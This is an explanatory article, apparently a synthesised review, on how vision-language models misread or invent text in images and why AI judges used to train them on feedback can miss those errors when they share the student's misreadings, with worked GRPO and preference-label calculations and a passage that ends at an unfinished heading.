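# Misread Text in Images and AI Feedback That Fails to Correct It

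## How models read text in images and how other models grade them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to transcribe scanned pages, answer questions about charts, read signs in photographs and operate software from screenshots. In all of these tasks, the answer can depend on a few printed characters. The model sometimes misreads those characters, or writes text that fits the context but that nothing visible in the image supports.

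Developers train many of these models on AI feedback, which consists of scores or preferences that one model (the judge) produces and another (the student) learns from. To check an answer about an image, the judge has to read the image too, using the same kind of mechanism as the student. It can therefore give a wrong answer a good grade, either because it repeats the student's mistake or because it doesn't check the image at all.

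### From pixels to tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model represents as long lists of numbers. An image must be converted to the same form before a language model can use it. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens, a projector (a learned connecting layer) converts those into the format the language model uses, and the language model writes the text.

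The encoder first cuts the image into small squares, or patches. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, give the sizes for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that they fine-tuned to transcribe documents. Its patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, and the projector joins each block of four into one token, so a token covers 32 by 32 pixels of the page. At 150 dots per inch, that square holds three or four characters of ordinary 10-point type, or about twenty characters of 4-point type. The token is a list of numbers of the same length in both cases, so there are fewer numbers per character when the type is smaller. The grid is uniform, so a blank margin gets as many tokens per square inch as a footnote.

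To see where small text gets lost, Rangapur and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the character at a given position from the encoder's output there. The probe was right 82% of the time with 3,796 tokens for the page, 40% with 1,024 tokens, and 11% with 144 tokens, barely above the 9% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell between the projector's input and output, from 84% to 76% on digits and from 56% to 41% on letters. A probe measures how readable a character is at that stage, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone. Column boundaries and merged cells remained almost as readable after the projector, which fits a familiar kind of failure where the table's layout is right but a digit is wrong.

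Using more tokens can help a model read text even when the image gets no sharper. On passages of tiny print, the same model passed 7.9% of tests with 266 tokens per page, 36.9% with 532 and 92.3% with 1,240. Enlarging the 1,240-token image added tokens but no detail, and the score still rose to 93.9%. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) attributes the limit to sampling, because text runs horizontally and neighbouring characters merge once the horizontal spacing of the token grid approaches the width of a character.

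Online services often shrink a large image before the encoder gets it. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the rules in *Know When to Zoom*. Recent Claude models receive images of at most 2,576 pixels on the long side. Gemini's default allows at most 1,120 tokens for an image of any size. OpenAI's default keeps the full image but rejects it above 30,000 patches. Vohra and Xu then tested how well seven models read random five-character codes, which could not be guessed from context. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes when capitals were 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide, but it needed capitals 12 pixels tall to do the same on an image 8,000 pixels wide.

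Recognition drops steeply as characters approach the size limit. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 86% of text when characters were 15 pixels tall but only 49% when they were 9 pixels tall.

### Predicting the text

The language part writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image and everything written so far:

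P(next token | image tokens, text so far)

The model predicts each piece of text from the image tokens, which carry the evidence of the page, and from the text so far, which it continues using what it learned in training about what usually comes next. Li and colleagues note that when small type or compression weakens the evidence, the output may rely on these learned expectations and include content the image doesn't support. The expectations often supply the right word when one is blurred in the middle of a sentence, but they give almost no help with the last digit of a price, because any digit would be plausible.

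Vision-language models can also misread legible text by replacing it with what they expect to see. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) report in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* that a model shown the typo "prbolem" will often return "problem".

Conventional optical character recognition (OCR, turning text in an image into characters) instead uses separate stages. A detector finds the words or lines, a recognizer converts each one into characters, and a last stage assembles the results, usually with coordinates for each piece. Lee and colleagues say that such systems have no language model to override what is on the page. This is roughly true of the two they tested, Tesseract and docTR, but some specialist recognizers since 2021 have had language modelling built in, so the difference is partly one of degree. Conventional OCR can still mistake one letter for another, and it omits any word the detector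 misses. But misread letters often produce non-words, which a reader or a spell-checker can spot more easily than a wrong word that fits the sentence.

### Misreadings and invented text

A model misreads text when it gets the characters, words or numbers in an image wrong. Inventing text is a separate error, in which the model outputs text that fits the context but has no visible support in the image.

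The distinction follows a working definition from *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), a study of scanned documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship. If the system reads an "e" as a "c" because the scan is poor, the study counts that as a recognition error. It counts a plausible word with no visual evidence as a hallucination, the usual term for made-up output. Plausible text that contradicts the image also counts as a hallucination, so the category includes a legible name transcribed as a different name. That error is still a misreading in the sense above, since there is real text at that spot and the output has it wrong. In practice, recognition errors and hallucinations are hard to separate, because nobody can tell from the output alone whether the system failed to make out the letters or favored a word that was likely in context.

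Errors differ with the kind of image. On typed lists of people, Gardella and colleagues found that models added invented names, even where the print was clear. On a chart, a model might misread a printed 15% as 12%. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe planting this same change in a correct answer to test whether judges notice it. If a shop sign is misspelled "COEFEE" and the model reports "COFFEE", it has misread the sign, even if the correction is sensible. If a screenshot cuts off an error message before its code number and the model gives a code anyway, it has invented the code. The sign and the screenshot are hypothetical examples, but the mechanism is the same as in the cases of "prbolem" and the extra names.

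An actual error from He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-OCR*, will serve as the running example. The image shows toy guns in a shop, with prices. Peter has $50, the shop takes 20% off for two or more, and the question asks for the least he can pay for as many as he can afford. OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a 2024 version, listed the prices and read one small "28.88" as "28.86". It then picked the two cheapest:

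- as read: $24.97 + $28.86 = $53.83, less 20%, gives $43.06
- as printed: $24.97 + $28.88 = $53.85, less 20%, gives $43.08

The response's plan and arithmetic are correct, but its answer is two cents off because it misreads an 8 on the tag as a 6. Another response in the same paper reads the tags correctly and gets $43.08 for this pair, but then reasons its way to a more expensive pair at $46.21. Anyone grading the two on reasoning alone would prefer the one with the misreading.

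### Counting character errors

The standard measure of such errors is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Changing "28.88" to "28.86" takes one substitution, so the distance is 1. The distance between "prbolem" and "problem" is 2.

Character error rate, or CER, divides that count by the length of the reference text, the text known to be in the image:

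CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the reference

One wrong digit in the price, which has five characters counting the point, gives a CER of 1/5, or 20%, for the price alone. The English test pages of Lee and colleagues average 3,531 characters, and the same error on a page of that length gives a CER of about 0.03%. Word error rate, which is the same calculation over words, is about 0.17% if the page has roughly 600 words. Neither rate accounts for whether the digit mattered.

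Many benchmarks report a similarity score, calculated by dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from one, which gives 0.8 for the price. The same calculation can compare two readings of one image without a reference text. *TeleOCR* (Cai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to find the reading on which several models most nearly agree.

### How well current models read

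Reading ordinary clean text is close to a solved problem for models. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.4% on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, compared with 98.1% for people. Li and colleagues compiled scores for full-page transcription as of October 2026 on OmniDocBench v1.6, a set of 1,651 pages. Eight leading document readers scored between 95.60 and 97.35 for text, on a scale where 100 means the output needs no edits. Some of the shortfall may come from the benchmark's rules for matching output to the page, since the scores depend on those rules.

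Every system on the leaderboard with an overall score above 95 is a small specialist model with at most 1.2 billion parameters. General-purpose vision-language models score between 83.76 and 93.70. The overall score also covers tables and formulas. The model used as a judge is usually general-purpose, so it may well read a dense page less accurately than the model it grades.

The remaining errors occur in the harder material. Rangapur and colleagues compare nine systems on another benchmark, olmOCR-bench. The systems pass 81% to 94% of the tests on long passages of tiny print, but only 42% to 58% of the tests on old scans.

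### Three ways to use a judge

Khan and colleagues sort the common uses of a judge by what it receives. In single-answer scoring, it gets the question, the image and one answer, and returns a score with a written justification. In pairwise comparison, it gets two answers and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also gets a reference answer, which it can treat as correct. An older benchmark, described in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), instead has the judge give a score from 1 to 5, choose between two answers, or rank several.

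The toy-shop answer places different demands on the judge in each grading setup. When the judge sees only the answer of $43.06, the plan is sensible and the addition is correct, so nothing in the text signals an error. To catch the mistake, the judge has to go back to the image and read a small tag without being prompted to. When the judge also sees an answer of $43.08, the disagreement points to the tag, but the judge must still read it to tell which answer is right. When $43.08 is given as the reference, the judge only has to compare two short numbers and hardly needs the image.

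References are scarce for open-ended questions, however, so a person or a model has to write them. A model wrote half of the reference transcriptions in Rangapur and colleagues' reinforcement-learning data, using only the page image. Khan and colleagues found that pairwise comparison was the most reliable of the three grading formats and single-answer scoring the least reliable.

### From grades to training data

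The simplest way to train on a judge's verdicts is to turn them into preference pairs. The student writes two answers to the same question, the judge picks one, and both go into the training set, marked as preferred and rejected. If the judge gives scores instead, the higher-scoring answer can be marked as preferred. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the student so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The pair doesn't record why the judge chose an answer, so if the judge chose it for its tidy layout and it contains "28.86", training reinforces both the layout and the wrong digit.

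Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, works with scores directly. The student writes several answers to one prompt, each gets a score, and training reinforces the answers above the group's average and discourages those below it. In the standard form, the push on answer *i* is

advantage of *i* = (score of *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives four answers to the toy-shop question, two of $43.08 and two of $43.06. A judge that reads the tag correctly scores the $43.08 answers 1 and the $43.06 answers 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the others. A judge that checks only the arithmetic gives all four answers a 1. Every score then equals the mean, so the advantages are all 0 and training does not discourage the misreading.

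Scores can also come from comparing each transcription with reference text instead of from a judge, as Rangapur and colleagues do. The same limit applies, because the student learns nothing from a group of transcriptions that all score alike. Before one experiment, they had the student transcribe each candidate page eight times, and the eight attempts agreed on 6,096 pages. The student already had 4,713 of those pages right and did uniformly poorly on 1,215. Suspect references caused the agreement on the other 168.

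## What follows when judge and student misread alike: a probability model

In the toy-shop example, the student wrote 28.86 for a price tag that reads 28.88. A judge can fail to penalize that error in three ways:

- The judge makes the same misreading. It also gets 28.86 from the tag, so the answer seems to match.
- The judge reads 28.88 correctly but doesn't lower the score.
- The judge never checks the tag, and grades the plan, the arithmetic or the layout instead.

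A judge may give full marks to an answer with an error because it misreads small type, doesn't use the image, or detects the error but doesn't lower the score. The score is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from it which one happened. The fix depends on the cause. A sharper image might help in the first case, but it won't help in the other two.

There are examples of each, though not all involve images. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions against another model's answers, and wrong answers passed whenever both models had made the same mistake. Khan and colleagues found that vision-language judges sometimes describe an error in their written justification without lowering the score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports similar cases in mathematics, where a judge named the key error in a solution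 but still scored the solution too high. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identifies only eleven questions on which three separately trained vision-language models ignored the relevant part of the image and confidently gave the same wrong answer, perhaps because they had learned similar expectations.

### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a judge compares two answers that are identical except that one uses 28.88 and the other uses 28.86. There are three possibilities:

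- With probability *c*, the judge reads 28.88 and picks the correct answer.
- With probability *s*, it shares the student's misreading, 28.86, and picks the wrong answer.
- With probability *u*, it has no usable reading, either because it didn't check the tag or because it read something else, such as 28.80. It then picks at random.

These probabilities add up to 1. A random pick is right half the time, so

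P(label favours the correct answer) = *c* + *u*/2

The label favours the misreading with probability *s* + *u*/2 and the correct reading with probability *c* + *u*/2. The correct reading's advantage is therefore *c* − *s*, so the labels favour the misreading on average whenever *s* exceeds *c*.

For example, if *c* = 0.6, *s* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.1, the label is right with probability 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, so about 650 of 1,000 labels favour the correct price. If *c* = 0.2, *s* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.1, the probability is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, and about 750 labels favour the misreading. In the second case, collecting more labels from the judge would only reinforce the wrong price more consistently.

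If *c* stays at 0.2 but the judge guesses at random in every case where it would have shared the misreading, then *s* = 0, *u* = 0.8, and the label is right with probability 0.6. The judge reads the tag correctly no more often than before, but its labels are now useful on average. For training, a judge that can't read the tag at all is therefore better than one that misreads it the same way as the student.

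Real judges probably don't pick at random when they have no reading. They may go by length, wording or layout. If such a judge picks the correct answer with probability *a*, the formula becomes *c* + *ua*. With *c* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1, *u* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.2, that gives 0.42, so the labels favor the wrong answer more often than the correct one, even though *c* is larger than *s*. This could happen if the answers with misreadings tended to be better written.

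It also matters whether the judge's misreadings vary between looks at the same tag. Take *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3 again. If those are the odds each time the judge looks at any given tag, a majority vote over many looks will usually get the price right. But if the judge always shares the student's misreading on 30% of tags, repeating the comparison gives the same wrong label for those tags every time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for models that train on their own majority answers. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may fail to show which answer is most likely. Larger samples only help with the sampling problem.

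### Scoring a group of answers

If all eight of the student's answers contain 28.86, a consistent judge gives them the same score, so under GRPO every advantage is zero whether the judge approves or rejects them. Even a perfect judge can't help, because the group contains no better answer to reinforce.

Groups with no correct answer could be common. If the student reads the tag correctly 5% of the time and writes 28.86 otherwise, the chance of such a group among eight answers is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

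Now suppose seven answers contain 28.86 and one contains 28.88, and the judge shares the misreading. It gives the seven wrong answers a 1 and the correct answer a 0:

- mean = 7/8 = 0.875
- standard deviation = √(0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 0.3307
- advantage of the correct answer = (0 − 0.875) / 0.3307 ≈ −2.65
- advantage of each misreading = (1 − 0.875) / 0.3307 ≈ +0.38

Training therefore pushes hard against the only correct answer and mildly towards the other seven. Other judges would have a different effect on the same group:

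| What the judge does | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 28.88 and scores accordingly | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Reads 28.88 but gives every answer full marks | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't check the tag and gives every answer full marks | 0 | 0 |
| Reads 28.86 and scores accordingly | −2.65 | +0.38 |

If the judge ignores the tag, the student learns nothing from the group, but if the judge shares the student's misreading, it trains the student to stop giving the right answer. The penalty on each correct answer is largest when correct answers are rare. It is −2.65 when one answer in eight is correct and −1 when four in eight are.

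The exact figures depend on the version of the formula. *OR Else* (2026) notes that there is more than one convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives advantages of −2.47 and +0.35. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the standard deviation, which gives −0.875 and +0.125. The signs are the same in every version.

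The same condition on *s* and *c* applies when the judge scores each answer separately. Suppose the judge approves an answer with probability *t* when it has no usable reading. It then approves the correct answer with probability *c* + *ut* and the misreading with probability *s* + *ut*, so the difference is again *c* − *s*.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed how GRPO behaves as this difference changes in *Rate or Fate?*. In their mathematical model, correct answers take over when the difference is positive and wrong answers take over when it is negative. At zero, training has no consistent direction. They also used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python code, and learning reversed at about the predicted point.

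The model also predicts that as long as the difference stays positive, judge errors merely slow training. But the calculation applies to one prompt at a time, and a judge's difference can be positive on average yet negative on particular images.

### Why a 98% accurate judge can miss most errors

Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 fields, such as prices, dates and names. The student misreads 20 of them and so does the judge, so each is 98% accurate. If their errors were independent, the expected number of fields that both misread would be

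1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.4

The judge would then miss at most about 2% of the student's errors. But both models' errors may cluster on the same difficult fields. Suppose the student makes 20 errors, and on 12 of them the judge misreads the text as the same wrong string. The judge approves those 12 answers, so it misses 12/20, or 60%, of the student's errors.

Measuring how often the judge is right would not reveal the problem. The judge correctly rejects the student's other 8 errors, wrongly rejects 8 correct answers because of separate misreadings, and approves the other 972 correct answers. That makes 980 correct verdicts out of 1,000, or 98%. A judge with independent errors would also be right about 98% of the time.

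Simple agreement between the two models is not very informative either. They are both right or both wrong on 984 fields, or 98.4%, but two independent models of the same accuracy would reach 96.1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an older measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

(0.984 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.59

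A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. CAPA, the paper's own measure, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits misread text, because a judge that reads 28.80 can still reject a student's answer of 28.86.

This judge would look useful in training because, on average, it approves correct answers far more often (about 99%) than wrong ones (60%). On the 12 shared misreadings, however, it approves the wrong string and rejects the right one. Training could correct the student's other 8 errors while reinforcing these 12. It could also teach the student the judge's 8 separate misreadings, if the student ever produces them. If both happened, the student would again have 20 errors, and the judge would approve all of them. The student's accuracy would still be 98%, but the miss rate would have risen from 60% to 100%.

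### Evidence that models share errors

Goel and colleagues argue that such overlap weakens AI oversight in general, where models grade or train other models. They had nine language models judge 39 models' written answers to exam-style questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They don't claim that similarity causes the higher scores, because testing that would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

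They also found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels improved less if the two made similar mistakes before training.

More capable models may make fewer errors but share more of them. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found it too, and in one of their datasets, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options.

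Choosing a judge from another model family helps somewhat. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family.

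These studies used text questions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked their own answers to medical questions about images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. In the 1,000-field example, this odds ratio is about 180 with shared misreadings and 1 with independent errors. But a judge that approved nearly everything would also have a high ratio, so the medical result doesn't show how much shared misreadings contributed to the mistaken verdicts.

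Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 vision-language models on three sets of questions about images, including one about text in photographs, and found that they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

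Some of this overlap may come from errors in the reference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge were wrong in the same places, but disagreement among the human raters may have contributed. If the reference is wrong, two models that read the image correctly will appear to share a mistake.

### Where the model could fail

The 1,000-field example depends on judge and student producing the same wrong string. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show what happens when wrong answers differ. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using its own most common answer as the label. At the start, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and so got no reward. Misreadings probably vary less than those answers, since only a few digits look like a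 blurred 8.

The probabilities can also change during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with a checker that accepted near misses, as a judge might accept 28.86 for 28.88. By about step 50 the checker was approving almost every wrong answer, and training stalled. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, so the error rate before training was a poor predictor of the outcome.

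Finally, the probability model treats each field separately, but training on one image can affect how the student reads others, which could limit the damage. Gupta and Joshi report on an experiment from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that trained models on wrong, model-generated answers to mathematics problems. Even when every label was wrong, scores fell by an average of only 9.8 percentage points across five benchmarks. But a method that adjusts GRPO for a known error rate failed on these labels, even when the researchers gave it the true rate.

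## What models misread and what they invent: controlled tests and archive scans

A judge is most likely to share a student's error when the error has a systematic cause, such as both models predicting the same word or missing the same small digit. Researchers have looked for such causes by printing text with some characters altered and checking how models transcribe it, and by comparing models' transcriptions of real scans with human transcriptions. Most of these studies measured one model at a time, so they are better evidence of which errors are systematic than of which errors two models would share.

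### Correcting legible text

Lee and colleagues built their test from 1,455 web texts (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), each printed on one page in 9-point type. They altered about 5% of the characters on a page in one of three ways. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Visual substitution swaps letters for ones that look similar ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaces every letter ("xkpmewqi"). The altered text is the correct answer, so a system that writes "standard" has made an error. The researchers asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text and didn't mention spelling.

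On clean English pages, 13 of the 15 systems had word error rates below 1.5%. Scrambling added between 0.12 and 6.90 percentage points:

| System | Type | Points added by scrambling | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | conventional OCR | 0.17 | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general-purpose | 0.13 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general-purpose | 1.94 | 24.0% |
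| Qwen3.5-4B | general-purpose | 2.29 | 27.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general-purpose | 6.90 | 46.4% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | document specialist | 1.40 | 53.7% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | document specialist | 3.42 | 58.6% |

The last column counts only the scrambled words that a system got wrong. olmOCR-2 got 4.8% of all scrambled words wrong, so it restored about 3% of all scrambled words to the original spelling. Qwen3.5-4B restored less than 1%. Even the models that correct text copy most scrambled words as printed.

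Accuracy on clean pages doesn't predict this behavior. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B each got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages. When the pages contained scrambled words, the error rate on the unaltered words rose to 0.41% for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.18% for Qwen3.5-4B. Larger models aren't reliably better. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL read clean pages more accurately than the 2-billion version, but scrambling added 1.88 percentage points to its error rate, compared with 1.04 for the smaller model.

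Explicitly telling the models not to correct anything helps only partly. The instruction cut the errors added by scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-4B, but it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

To find out when a model corrects a word, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of the visual ones, but never after random substitution, which leaves no recognizable word to restore. It corrected 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

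The researchers then compared the model's internal representation of each scrambled word, just before it answered, with its representation of the original. Of 20 corrections, 19 came from the quarter of words whose two representations were most alike. In several of its layers, the model gave the altered words more attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) than the originals, so it hadn't overlooked them.

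In about 4% of the altered cases, the model answered with an unrelated word, usually a prominent one from elsewhere on the page. When asked to read the altered word "health" in a listing of audiobooks about the keto diet, it answered "keto" under all three alterations.

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with signs in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*. When they edited photographs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa", models such as Qwen2-VL still answered with the original words. The researchers then assembled a benchmark of 1,730 samples from existing photo collections, emphasizing text that readers can't infer from context, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings.

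Liu and colleagues also examined the layers of two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Mini-Monkey. Layers that paid more attention to the region containing the text were less likely to favor the wrong word. When they mixed the output of the most attentive layer into the final one, scores on their benchmark improved by about 4%. This does not necessarily conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-VL-4B attended more to altered words and still corrected some of them, because Liu and colleagues compared layers within a model, while Lee and colleagues compared words. Some layers may register the printed letters and later ones override them.

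### Greek and Arabic pages with the letters mixed up

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, ran a harsher version of the test. They printed Ancient Greek and Arabic passages on artificial page images and gave them to five open vision-language models and two conventional recognizers, Tesseract and Kraken. They reordered the words in some versions and changed the letters in others. The most extreme letter changes redistributed all the letters of a sentence among its words, keeping the length of each word.

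Changing the word order had little effect, raising a vision-language model's median character error rate by at most 0.62 points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. Redistributing the letters raised the models' error rates by 12.6 to 42.5 points in Greek and 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic. The two conventional systems' error rates rose by 2.8 and 6.1 points in Greek and 2.5 and 5.7 in Arabic. The models therefore seem to depend much more on familiar words than on familiar sentences.

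It doesn't follow that they were replacing nonsense with real words. Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that the models may simply be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences. To separate the two explanations, they returned to real scans and calculated how much the image contributed to each token *t* that a model wrote:

gain(*t*) = log P(*t* | image, prompt) − log P(*t* | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the text written so far. If the gain is near zero, the model would have been about as likely to write the token without the page.

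If wrong words come from expectation, they should have a lower gain than small slips such as a wrong accent. On the Greek pages, their gain was 0.31 lower for olmOCR-2 but 0.68 higher for Qwen3-VL-8B, so something in the image had prompted Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words. Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, all three models had lower gains for wrong words, although the researchers treat that result as descriptive only. A wrong word that happens to be a real word is therefore weak evidence that the model was guessing from language.

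Results from an attempted remedy, M3ID, support the same conclusion. M3ID subtracts part of what the model would have predicted without the image, which should help in both languages if expectation is the main problem. It lowered the median character error rate of the two Qwen models by 1.06 and 1.73 points in Greek but raised it by 7.76 and 2.91 points in Arabic.

When vision-language models misread text, they produced real words more often than Kraken or Tesseract did. In Arabic, 44.5% of their misreadings were real words, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. In Greek, the figures were 27.2%, 17.1% and 21.2%. A dictionary might therefore still flag more than half of the models' misreadings, though the word lists behind these figures were short (19,901 entries for Greek and 31,243 for Arabic) and would have missed some real words.

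### Noticing spelling errors in photographs

A judge that checks a sign has to notice when the printed text differs from what one would expect. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related ability in *ReViCo*. They collected 1,229 photographs of signs, menus, labels and other everyday text, 730 in Chinese and 499 in English. Only some contain a spelling error, such as a cardboard notice on a bicycle that reads "SEAL" instead of "SALE". Models had to decide whether each image contained an error and, if so, find and correct it.

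Precision is the share of flagged images that contained an error. Recall is the share of images with an error that the model flagged.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | 97.4% |
| Seed-2.0 | 85.9% | 95.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high precision of the larger Qwen models to a tendency to judge images error-free by default. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly always right when it flagged an image, but it missed more than half of the errors. The 3-billion-parameter model flagged so many correct images that its verdicts were of little use. Newer commercial models largely lack this tendency to overlook errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead flags too many images.

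But low recall doesn't prove that a model misread the photograph. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B an exact human transcription, errors included, instead of the image, it still flagged only 39.7% of the images with errors. Some of this comes from the choice of material, since the annotators picked errors that only the surrounding scene reveals, such as "SEAL", which is a real word. On a sample of 200 images, people judged 94.5% correctly. They fully corrected 82 of the 100 images with errors, while the best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected 57.

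### Unfamiliar writing systems

Models behave differently when they can't read a script at all. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026), in *GlotOCR Bench*, tested 14 models on 16,375 short texts in 158 writing systems. They set the text in large type, at 48 pixels, on a white background, so neither small print nor a poor scan could explain the failures. They then sorted the outputs by script:

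- the right script, though not necessarily the right text: 12.5%
- a different script: 68.4%
- digits, punctuation or other output that belongs to no script: 13.1%
- nothing: 6.0%

These averages give every script equal weight, so they mostly reflect rare ones. In Latin script, the models transcribed 87.6% of sentences with a character error rate of at most 5%. The figure was 60.0% for nine other widely used scripts and 2.3% for the remaining 148. For 103 scripts, none of the 14 models ever answered in the correct script.

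The specialized document model dots.ocr returned no text in 42.1% of cases, which at least makes the failure obvious. Five of the other models almost never did this.

When models substituted the wrong script, it was usually Latin, Arabic or Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Some substitutions reflect a resemblance between related scripts, as when models turned Syriac into Arabic or Coptic into Greek. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that others mainly reflect how common a script is in training data.

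The researchers also tried telling GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. This raised the share of near-perfect transcriptions by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, and 125 of 149 scripts showed no change. For Chinese characters, however, the share rose by more than 20 points. Without this information, GPT-4.1 already recognized the script but tended to write a common character where the image showed a rare one. This is similar to reading "prbolem" as "problem", except that the model substituted a familiar character rather than a familiar word.

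### The Uruguayan archive

The 175 typewritten pages that Gardella and colleagues studied combine several of these difficulties. They date from the dictatorship and were scanned from microfilm in pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers used only models they could run on their own machines.

Vision-language models did best by median character error rate. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median of 1.72%, while the four conventional systems ranged from 5.74% (docTR) to 20.70% (EasyOCR). Qwen 3.6's mean was 11.17%, higher than docTR's 10.23%, because it transcribed most pages very well but failed badly on a few. The vision-language models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating text, often at a long row of dots.

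Failures of that size show up in the error rate, but wrong names barely affect it. A page with 2,000 characters and an error rate of 1.72% has about 34 character errors. Those could be 34 missing accents, or five or six surnames replaced by other surnames. Gardella and colleagues found replacements like this, with one person's name or one country swapped for another, usually where the print was clearly legible.

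The models also corrected spelling, though inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 changed the misspelled "avejas" to the correct Spanish "abejas" (bees) but copied the misspelled "permamentes" unchanged.

Most models filled one region of the scan that contained no recoverable text with plausible words. The researchers had told the models that accepted free-form instructions not to invent anything and to mark illegible passages. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from each model's predictions of likely text and not from faint traces on the page. The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how common they are.

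### Names, codes and chart values

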